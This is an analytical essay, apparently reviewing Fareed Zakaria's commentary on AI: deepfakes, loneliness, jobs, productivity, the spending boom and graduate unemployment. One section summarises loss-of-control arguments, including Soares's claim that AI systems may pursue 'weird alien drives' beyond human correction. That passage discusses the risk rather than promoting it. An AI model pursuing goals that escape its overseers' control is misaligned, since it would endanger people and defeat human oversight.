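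The timing supports Zakaria's argument, since Americans lost much of their trust in the press long before anyone could get a fake video from a chatbot. AI can't have started that decline, but it could make it worse. When the public trusts nobody to judge whether a recording is genuine, the question can't be settled, and a politician caught on tape can call it a fake. Zakaria's argument also counts against labeling AI-generated video, the usual technical remedy, because even accurate labels won't persuade people who think that whoever applies them is biased.

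### What remains human

By 2026 Zakaria was more interested in how people live with technology than in whether it deceives them. In CNN's *The State of U.S.-Israel War with Iran* (2026), broadcast on 31 May, he said that technology had spurred an epidemic of loneliness, which Covid had made worse. His guest, Bruce Feiler, had joined rituals in 16 countries for a book that recommends them as a cure. Feiler complained that AI was moving into moments when people used to gather, with "love bots, death bots, god bots". Zakaria asked why a ritual should work better than resolving to call one's friends more often. Feiler said that he had read 500 academic studies and that there was a great deal of evidence that rituals calm people under stress. Zakaria didn't press him on the gap between this claim and his larger promise that rituals can cure loneliness.

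The episode closed with the speech Zakaria had given at Bard College. He told the graduates that the danger of the AI age is that people will try to become too much like machines. They already talk of optimising their sleep, their networking and their personal brand. Students feel pressure to turn themselves into perfect résumés, and workers fear comparison with algorithms that never tire. He praised the Japanese craft of repairing broken pottery with veins of gold, which highlights the cracks instead of hiding them.

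In 2023 Zakaria found it haunting that people might stop trusting their own reason, but later, at Bard, he accepted that rational analysis "may increasingly belong to machines" and took comfort that human beings are "gloriously irrational". He listed democracy, along with jazz and poetry, among the things such creatures make. Yet voters have to weigh evidence and argument, and if they leave that to machines, they will struggle to notice when the machines, or the companies that own them, are wrong.

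Some of his supporting points were weak. He compared the brain's 20 watts with the hundreds of millions of watts that data centres draw to train AI. But a company trains a model once and then serves millions of people with it, while every brain needs years of learning. He also said that a toddler can do things that "still baffle machines". His first example was recognising a face in poor light, which ordinary phones do to unlock themselves. An argument for human worth that depends on what machines can't do gets weaker as the machines improve.

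His example of Beethoven is stronger because it doesn't depend on ability. A machine might write a flawless symphony, Zakaria said, but it would never know the anguish of a man who composed his Ninth when he was almost completely deaf. On this view, part of what moves an audience is knowing who made the music and what he went through to make it. Cameron's warning about deepfakes therefore deserves more weight than Zakaria gave it. A listener who can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a song, or whether the sad story behind it is true, loses some of what he values in human work.

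### An AI that need not be evil

In September 2026 the Czech weekly *Respekt* published Zakaria's *AI nemusí být zlá. Co když bude nelidská?* ("AI need not be evil. What if it is inhuman?"). According to the subtitle, our debates about AI safety miss the heart of the matter. *Respekt*'s public page shows only the title and subtitle, and the English original is hard to trace, so his premises and conclusion remain unknown. The title would fit a sequel to the Bard speech or an argument about machines with alien goals equally well.

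Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that people in the field were badly frightened that month. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

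Those who see loss of control as the main danger would agree that AI need not be evil, and have said so for years. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the problem, mocking the idea of a machine that makes speeches about humanity's obsolescence: "Only Evil Hollywood AIs do that." Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment introduced Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as one of the world's leading AI doomers. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and so get behaviour that nobody asked for. He said that if the systems keep getting smarter without coming to care about good things, they will pursue "weird alien drives" with far more power than people have. In this argument, the machine is dangerous because it is inhuman, even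 without malice, like the paper-clip machine that Zakaria had described to Schmidt.

Soares's argument depends on whether developers can train good aims into a system before it becomes too powerful to correct. Franzen doubts that AI will cause extinction and worries more about people using it to oppress and kill others. Soares's side can answer that a society may recover from propaganda, loneliness or even tyranny, but not from extinction, so even a modest chance of extinction should take priority. That is a good reason to put loss of control first, but not to neglect the other dangers. Governments could slow AI down only if enough citizens believed the experts who warn about it, and Zakaria's view of trust suggests that many would not.

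## Jobs, productivity and science

On Zakaria's programmes, the case for AI usually comes from people who build it or invest in it. Near the end of Schmidt's interview in CNN's 2023 special, Zakaria asked whether he was excited or scared. Schmidt said he had forgotten "the most important thing", and the interview ended after he imagined an AI doctor for the whole world, an AI tutor for every person, and solutions to problems in plastics, materials, energy and climate change. Climate change was an odd choice. Later in the same hour, Hinton told Zakaria that it already has a simple solution, to stop burning carbon, but that this is politically unpalatable to the oil companies. AI might help someone invent a cheaper battery, but it won't resolve that political opposition.

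Hinton expected chatbots to make many jobs much more efficient. He said this "huge increase in productivity" should be good for everyone, but he feared it would make the rich richer and the poor poorer. For example, if one clerk with a chatbot can do the work of five, the firm saves four salaries, and the money goes to its owners and customers. The other four clerks are worse off unless they find equally good work or the government redistributes some of the savings through taxes. Zakaria didn't pursue Hinton's concern.

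Hinton's fear assumes that AI works well enough to replace workers. In late 2025 Zakaria turned to a nearly opposite fear, that AI will disappoint its investors and the economy will suffer when they stop paying for it. Both could happen, because an invention can succeed while the people who financed it lose their money. The internet kept changing how people work long after the dot-com crash ruined many of its early investors.

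### Hoffman and Huang

Reid Hoffman appeared on CNN's *GPS* in February 2025 with a new book about what could go right with AI. Zakaria told viewers that Hoffman had founded several AI ventures and sat on Microsoft's board. Hoffman promised a medical assistant on every smartphone that would be better than an average family doctor and cost under five dollars an hour to run. He pointed out that most people have no doctor to ask at 11 p.m. He also promised a tutor in every subject for every age.

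Zakaria said there is "a bit of a contradiction" in expecting no unemployment if AI does everything that doctors, nurses and tutors do. Hoffman partly conceded the point. He expected AI to replace some people outright, in customer service for example, and many others to lose their jobs to people who use AI. He compared the difficult transition to the Industrial Revolution.

Zakaria then moved on to China without asking how long such a transition might last. Hand-weaving is a discouraging precedent. Wages and employment in the trade fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread, according to *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil's (2026) review for the Carnegie Endowment. Even if the change made the weavers' grandchildren richer, it didn't help the weavers themselves.

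When Zakaria interviewed Jensen Huang on CNN's *GPS* in July 2025, he was gentler about jobs than about China's army. He told Huang that Dario Amodei foresaw "a massacre of white-collar jobs". Amodei's warning, as quoted in the podcast host Derek Thompson's newsletter, was narrower. He said AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs."

Huang answered that higher productivity leads to job losses only if the world runs out of ideas. He said productivity and employment had risen together for 300 years. He was certain that AI would change everybody's work, and expected it to destroy some jobs and create many. Zakaria's only reply supported the argument: "And presumably A.I. will give us more ideas."

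The record supports Huang so far. Tawil notes that 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. But a new idea creates work for people only if they can carry it out better or more cheaply than a machine. If AI supplies both the ideas and the labour, the past three centuries are a poor guide to the future. Zakaria should have raised this objection with Huang, as he had come close to doing with Hoffman.

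Zakaria relayed Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI will cure all diseases. Huang said that engineers can teach AI the meaning of proteins and chemicals much as they teach it language, and that this is "essentially the process of drug discovery".

AlphaFold provides good evidence for part of this. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the system, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Researchers can confirm a prediction by comparing it with a shape measured in the laboratory. But a protein's shape is only a starting point for a drug. Chemists still have to find a molecule that acts on the protein, and doctors have to test whether the molecule is safe and helps patients, which takes years. AlphaFold therefore supports Huang's account of the method much better than it supports Hassabis's forecast.

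In the 2023 special, Zakaria said that AI could find cancerous growths "better than radiologists". Tawil also cites research in which AI models beat people at medical tasks. High scores on such tasks are promising, but patients benefit only if doctors act on the results and treatment improves.

### What to study

Zakaria is more confident about education. In 2015 he published a book defending the liberal arts. In Noema's *We Need The Liberal Arts More Than Ever In Today’s Digital World*, he argues that anyone can now make a $30 sneaker, but selling it for $300 takes branding, marketing and design.

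Zakaria saw support for this view in Huang's remark that AI would be "the revenge of the English major", because people can now program a computer in plain English. Hoffman broadly agreed when Zakaria put the remark to him, but said people would still need to understand the concepts behind code. "So, you still need science and the liberal arts," Zakaria concluded. He had believed this long before ChatGPT, but AI has since weakened part of the case, because a chatbot can now draft the sneaker's advertisement and sketch its design.

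He also asked Huang about an MIT study that compared people who used AI, people who used only a search engine and people who used neither. As Zakaria described it, the AI users later did worst on mental tasks. He thought the result made "some intuitive sense", since muscles weaken without use.

Huang hadn't read the study but believed his own mind was improving. He asks AI to teach him things he doesn't know, and has several chatbots criticise one another's answers. Zakaria concluded that people shouldn't use AI as a crutch for things they can already do. That is sensible advice for a chief executive who learned to think decades ago, but a student who has never written an essay unaided can't follow it because he doesn't yet know what he can do.

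He does not appear to have written a column on AI and education or work, so remarks like these are the closest thing to a statement of his views.

### The spending boom

Zakaria gave the danger of a collapse most attention in the autumn of 2025. He opened CNN's *GPS* on 26 October with *Financial Times* figures that he called "stunning": AI had accounted for 40 per cent of American economic growth that year and 80 per cent of stock market gains. He later told Karen Hao that the Harvard economist Jason Furman had put AI spending at 90 per cent of growth in the latest quarter.

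The growth figures need some care. The Nightly's *World economy shrugs off Donald Trump’s trade war, AI fears*, a reprint from *The Economist*, also gives a figure of about 40 per cent, but for all investment in information-processing equipment and software, including ordinary office computers and payroll programs. American companies import many of their AI chips, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

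Khaleej Times' *There are two types of economies*, a reprinted *New York Times* essay, cites an estimate that AI investment might reach 2 per cent of GDP in 2025, up from less than 0.1 per cent in 2022. It suggests that growth without this investment might have been around 1 per cent. This comparison may overstate AI's effect on growth, since companies would probably have spent some of the money on something else. The figures also measure what companies spend on AI rather than what they gain from it, and a new data centre adds to GDP even if nobody uses it.

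Hao was most worried about energy. She said OpenAI and Meta were planning sites the size of Manhattan, one of which would use as much energy as New York City. She cited a McKinsey report that estimated data centres would need two to six times as much energy as California consumes. In Memphis, 35 methane turbines were powering the supercomputer that trains Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, and polluting the air nearby. Zakaria responded that Musk was "the guy who started Tesla".

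He was more openly critical of the industry here than in any of his interviews with its leaders. He said it wasn't clear what difference winning the race makes, and asked whether it was "a testosterone fueled competition" among egotistical men. He also asked whether the companies would eventually have to show a return. Hao said they were in a huge bubble, since they would spend trillions of dollars in the next few years but had taken in only tens of billions. Even Google's advertising business, one of the most successful ever, earned less than $300 billion a year.

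She compared several years of future spending with revenue that was still growing, which makes the gap look larger than it is. She also said that businesses were no longer adopting AI by paying for subscriptions, and Zakaria did not challenge this. He ended by calling her view "sobering" but did not give his own.

Two weeks later, on the 9 November episode of CNN's *GPS*, he was more sceptical of the bubble argument. His guest was Andrew Ross Sorkin of the *New York Times*, who had just published a history of the 1929 crash. Zakaria began with the economist Robert Shiller's index of how highly investors value shares, which was at its highest in years. The only comparable peaks came just before the 1929 and dot-com crashes. Sorkin accepted the comparison and called radio "the Nvidia of its time".

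Zakaria then gave two reasons not to sell in a panic. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, had warned of "irrational exuberance" in 1996, four years before the dot-com bubble burst, so investors who sold on his warning would have missed years of gains. Zakaria also said that the companies doing most of the spending, such as Google, Amazon and Meta, were enormously profitable and were "not taking on debt."

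Sorkin replied that the debt was with the energy firms and property developers that build for the data centres. He added that the fibre-optic cable of the 1990s kept its value better than AI chips, which companies may have to replace after three or four years. This strengthens the case for worry, because someone could buy a bankrupt firm's cable cheaply and use it for decades, while chips bought the same way would soon be out of date.

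The wider economy is at risk because so much of it now depends on the AI boom. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told reporters that AI investment was helping to offset the harm from tariffs, according to Fortune (2025). He warned that business investment and consumer spending could fall sharply if the bubble burst. People could therefore lose their jobs in an AI bust even if AI had not automated any of their work.

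### Graduates and the missing first job

By May 2026 Zakaria had returned to the subject of job displacement. Unemployment among recent American graduates had been around 6 per cent for about a year, the highest in more than a decade apart from the pandemic. On CNN's *GPS*, he asked Derek Thompson whether AI was to blame. Thompson said the New York Federal Reserve had tracked graduates aged about 22 to 27 for more than 30 years. For the first time, their unemployment rate was higher than the general population's, by 20 to 25 per cent. (If the general rate were 5 per cent, theirs would be a little over 6.) The change came around 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

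Zakaria himself cautioned that the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, and that graduates are more likely to look than older people, some of whom have given up. Thompson agreed and had stronger evidence. The share of young people with jobs had fallen about as much among those who never went to college as among graduates, even though chatbots are best at the reading, writing and spreadsheet work that graduates do.

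He suspected interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in 2022 to cool the economy. Employers kept the workers they had but hired fewer new ones, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. Thompson writes in his newsletter that "it's hard to see any effect of AI at all" in the current labour market.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a Stanford paper of November 2025, which Tawil describes. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers. The figure is a comparison, and employers can shrink a group by not hiring, so it doesn't mean that 16 per cent of these young workers lost their jobs.

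Such a comparison is more informative than the national unemployment rate because high interest rates affect every occupation, though not equally. Software companies had hired heavily while borrowing was cheap, so higher rates could be expected to hurt programmers with or without AI. Tawil adds that other reputable sources dispute that AI has affected the labour market. AI is a plausible cause of some of the fall in entry-level hiring, but nobody has shown how much.

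Thompson ended with two precedents that he thought AI might resemble. The number of working horses in America fell by 99 per cent after the tractor arrived, while spreadsheets made office work cheaper and so created far more of it. However, AI agents increasingly work without the human operator that spreadsheets needed.

Zakaria's only firm conclusion was that a degree is still worth having. Thompson estimated that graduates earn up to a million dollars more over their lifetimes. That estimate is based on people who graduated before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what a degree will be worth in 2050 to someone who is 18 now.

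Trouble for graduates would also change the politics Zakaria describes. In his 9 November 2025 take, he said the main divide is now between people who do well in "a credential driven economy" and people who feel shut out. The backlash he has written about came mostly from the second group. If AI replaces junior lawyers and analysts, many people with credentials will feel shut out too.

### "Fears for now"

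On CNN's *GPS* on 16 August 2026, Zakaria asked whether corporate America's bet of hundreds of billions of dollars on AI would pay off, and when, "if at all", mass layoffs of white-collar workers would begin. He cited a 2025 McKinsey report in which 88 per cent of businesses used AI for at least one function but only 38 per cent had begun to extend it across the company.

Zakaria's guest, Asutosh Padhi of McKinsey, said that AI had made a substantial difference to about 6 per cent of companies. Padhi explained the delay by comparing AI with earlier economy-wide technologies. Electricity took 75 years to bring broad gains in productivity, computers took 50, and mobile phones and the internet took 25. Zakaria took this to mean that companies were at the start of a transformation that might take decades. But the intervals get much shorter, so Padhi's examples could equally suggest that AI will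 take less than 25 years.

Padhi saw "limited evidence" of job losses so far. In software, where companies have adopted AI fastest, entry-level openings had fallen while the total number of jobs kept growing. Zakaria concluded that "those mass layoff fears are fears for now". That is fair about layoffs, but layoff counts would not show the effect on beginners if employers adjust by hiring fewer of them.

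The slow spread also helps explain why AI's effect is hard to see in national productivity (output per hour of work). Tawil describes a trial at Procter & Gamble in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on product-innovation problems. Yet if companies with 6 per cent of the workforce raised their output per hour by a fifth, national productivity would rise by only about 1.2 per cent. Furman and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argue that AI has begun to affect the statistics. Even a clear rise in productivity wouldn't prove them right, because productivity also rises when firms buy other equipment or close their least efficient branches.

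Labour's share of national income, the part that goes to workers in pay and benefits, would be a better test of Hinton's fear because it falls when output grows faster than total pay. But it can also fall because workers have lost bargaining power or because profits are high for some other reason, so economists would need to check whether it fell most in the industries that use AI most. Neither Zakaria nor his guests mentioned it in these interviews.

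After Padhi, Zakaria interviewed the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, introducing her by recalling the backlash that followed globalisation and the internet. Raimondo wanted to prepare without waiting for the evidence. She called herself an AI optimist and expected AI to create more jobs in the end, but she feared the transition. Her father had lost his job at a Rhode Island watch factory at 56, when the work moved to China.

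Raimondo had raised $600 million, much of it from companies, to test remedies with state governors of both parties. The remedies include a year of service for entry-level workers and wage insurance, which typically covers part of the difference in pay when someone who loses a job takes a worse-paid one. Tawil also recommends trying wage insurance, because it could help under several forecasts. It would help a call-centre worker who can find other work at lower pay, but would do little for her if AI had taken that work too.
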